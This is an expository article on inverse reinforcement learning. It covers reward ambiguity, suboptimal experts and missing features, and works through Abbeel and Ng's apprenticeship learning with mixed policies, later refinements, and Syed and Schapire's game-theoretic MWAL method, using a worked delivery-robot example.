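# Why Inverse Reinforcement Learning Fails, and What Mixed Policies and Better Features Can Repair

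## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and two ways it fails

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives every situation a number, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of behaviour, typically a skilled person's, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a cost function from the optimal way of controlling a system. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to estimate utility functions.

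Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive in practice because rewards are hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a person trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, choice of lane and much else. Both could drive competently but doubted that they could state the right weights for these factors, so demonstrating the task is easier than specifying its reward.

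The inference assumes that the demonstrator, known in the literature as the expert, acts well by the standard of its own reward. It also assumes that the quantities the learner records can express that reward. People make mistakes and records have gaps, so a learner that takes both conditions for granted can return a badly wrong reward.

### From rewards to feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s) for each state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the average total discounted reward from following it.

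Abbeel and Ng, like most early work, build the reward out of features. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as whether the car has just hit something. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is a list of weights, the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), meaning each feature times its weight, added up. The value of a policy then simplifies:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

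The weights depend neither on time nor on chance, so they can move outside the expectation. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the vector of the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Two policies with the same μ earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are.

### A delivery robot

In an invented example, a robot can carry one parcel a day, and each morning its human operator picks one of four plans. Under Lawn, the robot takes the urgent parcel across a garden, always arriving in time but always ruining a flower bed. Under Path, it takes the urgent parcel round the garden and arrives in time on eight days in ten. Under Street, it always delivers an ordinary parcel, and under Stay, it remains in its depot. The features are urgent parcels delivered, ordinary parcels delivered and damage, and the true weights are (0.4, 0.2, −0.4). A day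 is short enough to ignore discounting.

The operator is the expert here, though not a very good one. The operator chooses Path on 50% of mornings, Street on 40%, and Stay on 10%, with no good reason for choosing Stay.

| Policy | Urgent | Ordinary | Damage | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Street | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Path | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
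| Expert | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

The expert's value is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24. Choosing Path every morning would earn 0.32, so the expert gives up a quarter of the available reward.

### Too many rewards fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes: given a policy that is optimal, find the reward function that it optimises. They also worked out which rewards qualify. Label the expert's action in each state a₁, and let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes it, with Pₐ the same table for some other action a. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

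(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that the states the expert's action leads to be worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to.

Setting R to zero satisfies this condition, since both sides are then zero. Every policy has the same value, so the expert's is optimal along with the rest. With weights (0, 0, 0), all five rows of the robot's table have value 0. A constant reward has the same effect in a task that never ends. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero reward but, as Skanda Vaidyanath notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it. Ng and Russell instead used a rule of thumb. They preferred rewards that put the largest gap between the expert's action and the next best,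 with a penalty on the size of the rewards to keep them simple. This is a reasonable convention, but the expert's behaviour gives no evidence for it.

The zero reward is the simplest example of reward ambiguity, in which many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Potential shaping produces a less obvious family of examples. Pick any function Φ of the state, and add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for Φ of the starting state. Every policy gains that same amount, so their ranking does not change. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that the same holds for an expert who chooses at random but favours better actions, and that no amount of data removes the ambiguity.

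Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward an expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on both has nk unknown numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must sum to one, so a complete record of a randomising expert's policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n undetermined, one for each state. A flawless expert's record reveals less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how ambiguous the reward is in both cases. An expert who errs in a known, regular way reveals more than a flawless one, because how often they choose a wrong action shows how much worse that action is.

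Some recent work keeps the full set of candidate rewards, called the feasible reward set, to avoid picking one too early. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, but they still have to deal with constant rewards, which are in the set and which a solver may well return.

### Recovering the reward or matching the expert

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. It may not matter at all in apprenticeship learning, where the learner only has to perform the task as well as the expert in the same environment. Since value equals w·μ, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations earns what the expert earns under every possible w, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their method may never find the true weights. Matching may require a mixed policy, which picks one of several policies at the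 start of each episode. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that most ambiguity is harmless when the learned reward is used only to compute an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data.

Recovering the reward itself is the harder aim, but some purposes require it. An economist predicting how people will respond to a new regulation needs their actual preferences, because their old habits reflect the old rules. Cao and colleagues show that, for experts who randomise in a particular way, observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Econometricians more often assume values for the payoffs that behaviour leaves undetermined. Kang describes a well-known study of bus engines in which the payoff from replacing an engine is an input to the model and the other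 payoffs are calculated from it. Without such extra information, using an inferred reward in a new environment is risky. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on the next state as well as the current one, a reward can fit the training environment perfectly and still take any values wherever the new environment behaves differently.

The two aims also lead to different results when the expert is mediocre. Matching the robot's operator earns only 0.24, but someone who knew the true weights could compute that Path earns 0.32.

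### When the expert does not act optimally

So far the trouble has been an excess of answers. A suboptimal expert can produce the opposite, and the robot's operator does. Suppose an observer records only the two kinds of parcel and looks for weights w₁ (urgent) and w₂ (ordinary) under which the operator is optimal. The operator's value is 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂, and it has to be at least that of each alternative:

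- Against Stay: 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂ ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.
- Against Path: 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂ ≥ 0.8w₁, so w₂ ≥ w₁.
- Against Street: 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂ ≥ w₂, so w₁ ≥ 1.5w₂.

The comparisons with Path and Street together give w₂ ≥ w₁ ≥ 1.5w₂, which is possible only if w₂ is zero or negative. Then w₁ is zero or negative too, and since their sum cannot be negative, both are zero. The only reward that fits is therefore zero everywhere, which would fit any behaviour.

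This is because the operator, plotted by parcels delivered, lies strictly inside the triangle with corners Stay, Street and Path. A linear score over a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner or along an edge, unless it is constant over the whole triangle. The operator is inside the triangle because of the idle mornings. With the same number of trips by Path and Street on all other days, the operator would deliver 0.4 urgent parcels and 0.5 ordinary ones, which is a point on the edge between Street and Path.

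Adding the damage feature does not fix the inference. None of the plans in the three inequalities above causes damage, so the inequalities do not change and both parcel weights are still zero. The comparison with Lawn adds only that the damage weight cannot be positive. The observer would conclude that the operator cares about flower beds and is indifferent to parcels. The operator's errors cause this failure, and it would occur even with a perfect set of features.

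The standard response is to replace the requirement of optimality with a behavioural model, an assumption about how actions depend on reward. In the Boltzmann model, also called noisily rational, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An expert with a large β almost always chooses the best action, while one with β = 0 chooses uniformly at random. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines behavioural evidence with prior knowledge to obtain a probability distribution over rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential to entire paths. Among all distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average feature counts, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which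 adds the fewest further assumptions. When each action's outcome is certain, a path's probability is proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the path's feature counts.

The two models differ when routes branch. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits evenly at the first junction, so it gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, even though all three have the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the route that maximum-entropy IRL rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a rule that predicted the fastest route. The gain over the action model is small, though statistically significant,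 and the larger benefit is that the method no longer fails when behaviour is imperfect.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from imperfect behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is imperfect in a particular way. Skalse and colleagues point out that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so learning algorithms are often misspecified, meaning that their models don't allow for how people actually behave.

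### When the features cannot express the reward

The reward can also be misspecified. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the part the features don't capture in state s. The representation error is the largest absolute value of ε(s) over all states, using the weights that make this maximum smallest. If the robot's damage feature is removed, the true reward is still −0.4 when the robot is in the flower bed and has not yet delivered anything. Both parcel features are zero there, so any choice of weights gives a reward of 0. The parcel weights can be exactly right in all other states, so the representation error is 0.4.

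Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm's shortfall against the expert grows at most in proportion to this error. This is a useful guarantee when the error is small, but here the error is as large as the reward for an urgent parcel. Ng and Russell had already partly allowed for the problem. According to Vaidyanath, because the true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, their method for large state spaces lets the reward violate some optimality conditions but counts each violation double.

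An observer may be unable to tell a missing feature from a careless expert. Ziebart and colleagues mention both as common reasons why no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly best. Suppose a second, flawless operator chooses Path every morning. An observer without the damage feature sees 0.8 urgent parcels delivered a day, where Lawn would have delivered 1, and takes the choice for a mistake. The only non-zero weights that make Path optimal are absurd, because they give urgent parcels no value and ordinary parcels a negative one.

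A noise model can conceal the gap. Fitting the Boltzmann model to the first operator's choices, using the parcel features alone, gives best weights of about 0.38 for urgent parcels and 0.93 for ordinary ones, with β absorbed into the weights. This reverses their true order. On these features, Lawn is the best way to deliver urgent parcels, but the operator never uses it, so the fit gives urgent parcels a low weight to account for this. Fitting the same choices with the damage feature included gives parcel weights of about 2.0 and 1.4, which is the right order, while the damage weight diverges to minus infinity because the operator never causes any damage.

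Both fits reproduce the average deliveries exactly, so an observer who keeps only those averages cannot see that anything is wrong. A log of the plans would reveal the problem, because the fit without damage predicts Lawn on 23% of mornings and the true figure is zero. Even with the log, the observer could not tell why the operator avoids Lawn, since an operator who dislikes gardens for no reason would leave the same record as one who is protecting the flowers.

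## Highway driving in 2004: matching the expert by mixing policies

The 2004 algorithm of Abbeel and Ng avoids much of this difficulty because it does not need to explain the expert's reasons. It infers rewards only to generate policies.

The algorithm's guarantee covers approximate matches as well as exact ones, and it rests on a short argument. Suppose the learner has a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, written μE. Then for any weights w, the two values differ by

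|w·μ(π̃) − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μE‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second step needs w to have length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng ensure this by admitting only rewards whose weights, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1. The robot's true weights of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4 just qualify. A learner that gets within ε of the expert's feature expectations therefore loses at most ε, whichever admissible reward the expert had in mind.

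Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe the same aim in terms of the worst case. If the true reward weights could be any vector of length up to 1, the learner's greatest possible loss relative to the expert is the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, so matching them minimises that loss.

### Collecting policies to mix

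One policy is often not enough to match the expert, because reinforcement learning returns corners of the set of attainable feature expectations and an imperfect expert, like the robot's operator, may lie inside it. The algorithm therefore collects several policies and averages them. Its max-margin version works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin t.
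3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step because it guesses a reward that would explain why the expert behaves differently from every policy in the collection. Geometrically, it finds the widest gap between one point and a group of points, so standard software for support vector machines, a classification method, can solve it. The margin t is the distance from μE to the convex hull of the collected policies' feature expectations. When the algorithm stops, some weighted average of those feature expectations lies within ε of μE.

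The projection method does without the special software. It keeps a single running average μ̄, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations, and takes w = μE − μ̄ as the next weights. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for w, with feature expectations μ′. The average then moves along the straight line towards μ′ and stops at the point closest to μE:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), where α = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖²

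Each move brings μ̄ closer to μE. The new policy is the best available under w, so it scores at least as well as the expert, and μ′ therefore lies at least as far as μE in the direction of w. The line from μ̄ to μ′ must then pass closer to μE than μ̄ is.

With k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of iterations of order at most

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

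The number of states does not appear in this bound, which is an advantage in large environments. But halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples the bound. Each iteration also requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which Ho and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to using the method at scale.

After the algorithm stops, a final calculation finds the probabilities λᵢ, summing to 1, that bring the average Σλᵢμ(πᵢ) as close as possible to μE. The mixed policy draws policy πᵢ with probability λᵢ.

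### Mixing the robot's plans

Suppose the learner uses only the two parcel features, starts from Stay, and accepts a distance of 0.15. The operator delivers 0.4 parcels of each kind a day, so μE = (0.4, 0.4).

| Round | Running average | Weights w | Distance to expert | Best plan for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.566 | Lawn |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | Street |
| 3 | (0.262, 0.345) | (0.138, 0.055) | 0.149 | None needed |

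In round 1, Lawn and Street tie at 0.4, while Path scores 0.32. In the table, the solver returns Lawn, but returning Street would lead to the same distances. Moving 40% of the way from Stay to Lawn gives the right number of urgent parcels but no ordinary ones, so the next weights reward only ordinary parcels and Street scores highest. Moving 34% of the way towards Street then brings the average within the tolerance.

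At that point the running average puts 39% on Stay, 26% on Lawn and 34% on Street. The final calculation reweights the same three plans to 20% Stay, 40% Lawn and 40% Street, which matches the operator's deliveries exactly.

For any parcel weights w₁ and w₂, the mixture earns 0.2 × 0 + 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂, the same as the expert. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one of the three plans must do at least as well as the expert. With the true parcel weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and ignoring damage, the expert earns 0.24, Lawn 0.4, Street 0.2 and Stay 0. Someone who didn't know the weights could not tell which plan beats the expert, because Stay would be the best plan if both weights were negative.

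All this holds only for rewards that the two features can express, but the true reward also counts damage. The mixture ruins the flower bed on 40% of mornings, so its true value is 0.08, a third of the expert's 0.24. No component matches the expert any longer, because Street earns 0.2 and the others earn nothing. Nothing led the algorithm to Path either, because when only parcels count, Lawn beats Path if urgent parcels have a positive weight, and Stay beats it if they have a negative one.

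A different mixture of 10% Stay, 40% Street and 50% Path, which is what the operator actually does, would have matched the same deliveries and done no damage. Ziebart and colleagues make the general objection that matching a suboptimal expert takes a mixture, many mixtures match equally well, and Abbeel and Ng give no way of choosing among them. Maximum-entropy IRL does choose one, with the same guarantee. Fitted to the operator's deliveries, it would take Lawn on 23% of mornings and earn about 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the earlier algorithm. The improvement comes from spreading the choice over all four plans, and the method uses no more information about the flower bed than the earlier algorithm did.

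### Drawing once, or letting a designer choose

A mixed policy picks one component policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so its feature expectations are the weighted average of the components' feature expectations. Picking a new component at every step would not guarantee this.

A robot stands in the middle of a corridor with a charging point two steps away in each direction. One policy always goes left and the other always goes right, so each reaches a charger in two steps. If the robot picks one of these policies at random at the start and sticks with it, it also reaches a charger every time. If it picked again before the second step, it would end up back in the middle half the time.

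Abbeel and Ng conclude that a mixture of at most k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features, can match the expert as closely as the whole collection can. They rely on Carathéodory's theorem, by which any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. With two features, any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. The robot operator's point is strictly inside the triangle formed by Stay, Lawn and Street, so all three policies are needed to match it.

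As an alternative to mixing, Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the system's designer examine the policies and pick an acceptable one. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert's performance under the true reward, and the designer has to examine at most k + 1 policies to find it.

The alternative uses human judgement, which may cover things the features leave out. A designer who watched the robot would presumably reject Lawn after seeing the flower bed and Stay after seeing nothing happen. That leaves Street, which earns 0.2, less than the operator but much more than the mixture's 0.08. But someone has to watch the policies and recognise good behaviour, which may be difficult when failures are rare or the task is unfamiliar.

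### The gridworld and the highway

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About one region in ten carried a reward of random size. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts sent it in a random direction instead. The experts were optimal, so the test did not show how the methods handle careless ones. Over 40 runs, the max-margin and projection methods approached the expert's feature expectations at similar speeds, with projection slightly faster.

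They then compared the algorithm with three simpler ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and acted randomly elsewhere. The second chose actions in each region as often as the expert did there, and the third always took the expert's most common action in that region. The two region-based methods never reached the expert's performance, because a good route may need different moves within one region. The algorithm came close after far fewer demonstrations than the first method needed. However, its score was the value of the best policy in its collection. Picking that policy requires the true reward, so the comparison does not measure what a user would get from the mixture.

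The highway study tested whether the method could learn a driving style. The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because its speed was fixed, the car sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features recorded the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane.

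One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, giving 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The third driver favoured the right-hand lane but left the road to avoid cars there, and the fourth drove beside the road and came back to hit cars in that lane. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored other traffic. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each style.

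The table gives percentages of driving time, with the demonstration first and the learned policy second. The last column gives the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the learned policy.

| Style | In collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road, right | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 | 0.234 |
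| Right lane, nice | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.009 |

The learned policies clearly reproduce the styles. The largest discrepancy is in the nasty driver's choice of lanes, where the learned car spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the demonstrator 47%. This may not matter much, because the nasty driver's main aim is to hit other cars. The inferred weights also mostly look sensible, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. However, the middle-lane driver was supposed to be indifferent to other cars but received a slightly positive weight on collisions.

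Abbeel and Ng picked all five driving policies by inspection, so the best-known demonstration of the method did not use a mixed policy. There was also no true reward to score the policies against, so they were judged by how closely they resembled the expert's driving. The demonstration is good evidence that the search generates policies worth choosing from, but the evidence for mixing them comes from the theorem and the convergence measured in the gridworld.

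### Replacing the mixture with one policy

Drawing a whole policy at random is awkward in practice, and Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that it is never necessary. For any mixed policy, there is a stationary policy with the same expected reward. A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

The construction uses x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. For any stationary policy, these counts have to balance, so that the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The balance equations are linear, so a weighted average of several policies' counts satisfies them too. Syed and colleagues prove that any non-negative solution belongs to some stationary policy. For components πⱼ with counts xⱼ and mixing probabilities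 λⱼ, that policy is

π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, a) / Σₐ′ Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, a′)

The formula weights each component by how often it visits the state. In the corridor, both policies start in the middle, so the combined policy goes left or right with equal probability. Only the left-going policy reaches the cell to the left, so from there the combined policy continues left. The combined policy always reaches a charger, unlike the robot that draws a policy again at each step.

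Computing the visit counts can be slow. Syed and colleagues timed the conversion on a related algorithm, which can sometimes beat the expert because its input specifies whether each feature is good or bad. On a 128 by 128 grid, the version that returned a mixture took 308 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value. The version that computed visit counts and returned a stationary policy took 4,953 seconds, though they suspected repeated calls to their solver caused most of the delay. Solving for a stationary policy directly with a single linear program took 80 seconds.

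Ho and colleagues train a single randomised policy, such as a neural network, instead of a collection. They adjust its parameters in small steps that reduce its worst-case loss against the expert. This avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem at each iteration, and they trained controllers from scratch on tasks with over 600 continuous observations. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the search may settle on a policy that no small change would improve but that is still far from the best.

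### The Frank-Wolfe connection

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised the projection method as the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. At each step, the algorithm finds the point of the set furthest in the direction of steepest descent and moves part of the way towards it.

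In apprenticeship learning, the set is the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies, and the function is half the squared distance to μE. The direction of steepest descent from μ̄ is μE − μ̄, which is the projection method's next reward. Finding the furthest point of the set in that direction is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The method is practical because it doesn't require listing the corners of the set, which would be infeasible when the 128 by 128 grid has 4 to the power of 16,384 deterministic policies.

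Known results about Frank-Wolfe then remove the logarithmic factor from Abbeel and Ng's bound, leaving on the order of k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) iterations. They also suggest a faster variant that uses "away steps". The standard method can reduce an unhelpful policy's share only by moving towards other policies, so early choices are slow to leave the mixture. An away step takes weight directly from a policy that is keeping the average far from the expert's.

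With away steps, the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε), although convergence can still be slow when the set is badly proportioned. Zahavy and colleagues found that away steps sped up convergence in a small gridworld and a driving simulator, averaging ten runs of each. The search still aims to match the expert's average behaviour.

### What a perfect match still copies

The inequality at the start of the argument limits the difference in value in both directions, so a learner within ε of the expert can't do much worse or much better under any admissible reward. If the robot's learner also had the damage feature, the only mixture matching the operator would be 50% Path, 40% Street and 10% Stay. This mixture would protect the flowers and bring the value back to 0.24, but it would also reproduce the idle mornings.

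The mixture also matches the expert only on average. A driver who always travels at 60 kilometres per hour has the same mean speed as a mixture that makes half its trips at 40 and half at 80, but none of the mixture's trips resembles the driver's. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show when this matters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward is the same whether one plans for a single run or for the average of infinitely many, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. If the aim is to resemble the expert's behaviour in each run, the best policy for a single run can differ from the best policy for the average.

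In one of their examples, the expert spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. Over 1,000 runs of 12 steps each, a policy designed to match those proportions on average missed them in some runs, while a policy that took account of what had already happened in the run matched them every time. Syed and colleagues' stationary policy also ignores the history of the run, so replacing a mixture with it would not solve the problem. Matching the proportions in every run is important for a patient who receives a treatment plan once, but much less so for a warehouse robot that repeats its task all day.

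### When the learner cannot behave like the expert

So far, some mixture of the learner's policies has always been able to match the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners for which no mixture can. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at an intersection, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies.

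Suppose the delivery robot can't use the street or cross the lawn, so only Stay and Path remain. The closest it can get to (0.4, 0.4) is (0.4, 0), which it reaches by choosing each plan half the time. The distance between the two points stays at 0.4 however long the algorithm runs, and the true value of this mix is 0.16. Choosing Path every morning would double the true value, but the robot would then deliver more urgent parcels than the operator does, which is an error under the matching criterion.

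Espinosa-Dice and colleagues separate this misspecification error from the errors caused by too few demonstrations or imperfect optimisation, because neither more data nor more computation reduces it. They show that a learner that knows the environment's dynamics can still come close to the best match its policies allow by comparing every pair of policies against the demonstrations. Comparing every pair is infeasible for neural networks, which can represent too many policies.

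They also cite a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to the expert or a simulator grows in proportion to the number of candidate policies, even if the expert reveals the value of each action. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that access to the expert's values does not improve the statistical guarantee when the expert's policy lies outside the learner's set of policies.

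Progress therefore requires an extra assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that, in the states the expert visits, the learner's policies can achieve nearly all the improvement that any policy could, whatever the reward. If they fall short of this by at most ε_Π, then after n rounds in episodes of H steps, and with unlimited demonstrations, the loss is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R| / n)

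where ε is now the error of the policy optimiser and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. More computation can reduce the second and third terms but not the first. The bound applies to the average of the policies from all n rounds, taken over whole trajectories, which is a mixed policy with equal probabilities. As in the highway study, however, the algorithm as written returns a single policy, the one with the lowest validation error.

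Some fast IRL methods start practice episodes from states in the expert's demonstrations, so the learner doesn't have to find those states by itself. This can waste effort if the learner could never reach them. For example, a humanoid might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point but still be unable to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead recommend adding starting states from policies that the learner can carry out.

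The tests used a simulated four-legged robot in mazes where a barrier blocked the expert's route or a time limit put the second half out of reach. In the more severe case, practising from reachable states was the only interactive method that solved the maze. It also sped up learning when the learner's limbs and joints differed from the expert's. The starting states came from the best policy available to the learner, which a designer would not normally have.

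A learner may also fail to copy the expert because its model is too small. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) let the learner query the expert for actions in states the learner reaches on its own runs. They prove that the learner then only needs a model that can represent the expert's value function, which is the reward that would follow each action if the expert took over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy, which may include arbitrary choices between equally good actions.

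Viano and colleagues' algorithm outperformed both direct copying and a method that queries the expert but imitates its actions, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The result is compatible with the lower bound because it adds the assumption about the value function. They also prove that, under this assumption alone, a learner that has only recordings needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible policies. Abbeel and Ng's learner falls between these two cases because it could try policies in the simulator but could not query the driver.

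## A reckless driver as expert: doing better when each feature's direction is known

A learner that matches a reckless driver's feature expectations will drive recklessly. Syed and Schapire raised this objection in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly. Syed and Schapire's method can do better than the expert, but it requires knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad.

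Designers can often say whether each feature is good or bad. They can know that collisions are bad, for example, without knowing how heavily to weight them. The designer reverses the sign of each bad feature, so that every true weight is zero or positive. Syed and Schapire also assume that the weights add up to 1, which only fixes the scale of the reward.

### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game between two players. The learner picks a mixed policy ψ, and an adversary picks the weights that make ψ compare as badly as possible with the expert. The value of the game is

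v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μE]

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary can always do its worst by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares least well with the expert. The learner therefore looks for the mixed policy whose smallest advantage over the expert, taken across the features, is as large as possible. If it finds that policy, it earns at least v* more than the expert, whichever admissible weights are the true ones.

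The value v* is never negative. To prove this, Syed and Schapire use John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that the value is the same if the adversary moves first. Once the adversary fixes the weights, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward. The best deterministic policy for that reward earns at least as much as the expert does.

The same argument shows that v* is positive exactly when no admissible weights make the expert optimal, and zero otherwise. It is positive for the robot's operator, because zero was the only reward on the two parcel features that made the operator optimal, and weights that add up to 1 cannot all be zero. The operator can therefore be improved on because of the same idle mornings that prevented us from inferring a useful reward.

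With both kinds of parcel marked as good, the plans compare with the operator's average of 0.4 deliveries of each kind as follows.

| Plan | Urgent | Ordinary | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Lawn | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Street | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Path | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Half Lawn, half Street | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

An equal mixture of Lawn and Street gives 0.5 on both features, 0.1 more than the operator on each. No mixture can guarantee a larger margin, because if the adversary weights the features equally, no plan beats the operator by more than 0.1. At the true parcel weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and ignoring damage, the mixture earns 0.30 and the operator 0.24. The gain is 0.06 instead of 0.1 because the two weights add to only 0.6.

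### Multiplicative weights

A linear program can solve a small game of this kind, but here the learner has one possible move for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire therefore adapt a method that Yoav Freund and Schapire had developed for games too large to write out. The adapted version, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrations, and give all k features equal weight.
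2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations μ, and for each feature i calculate Gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μE,ᵢ) + 2) / 4. This rescales the policy's advantage over the expert to a number between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power Gᵢ, where β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
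5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the mixed policy that gives each of the T policies probability 1/T.

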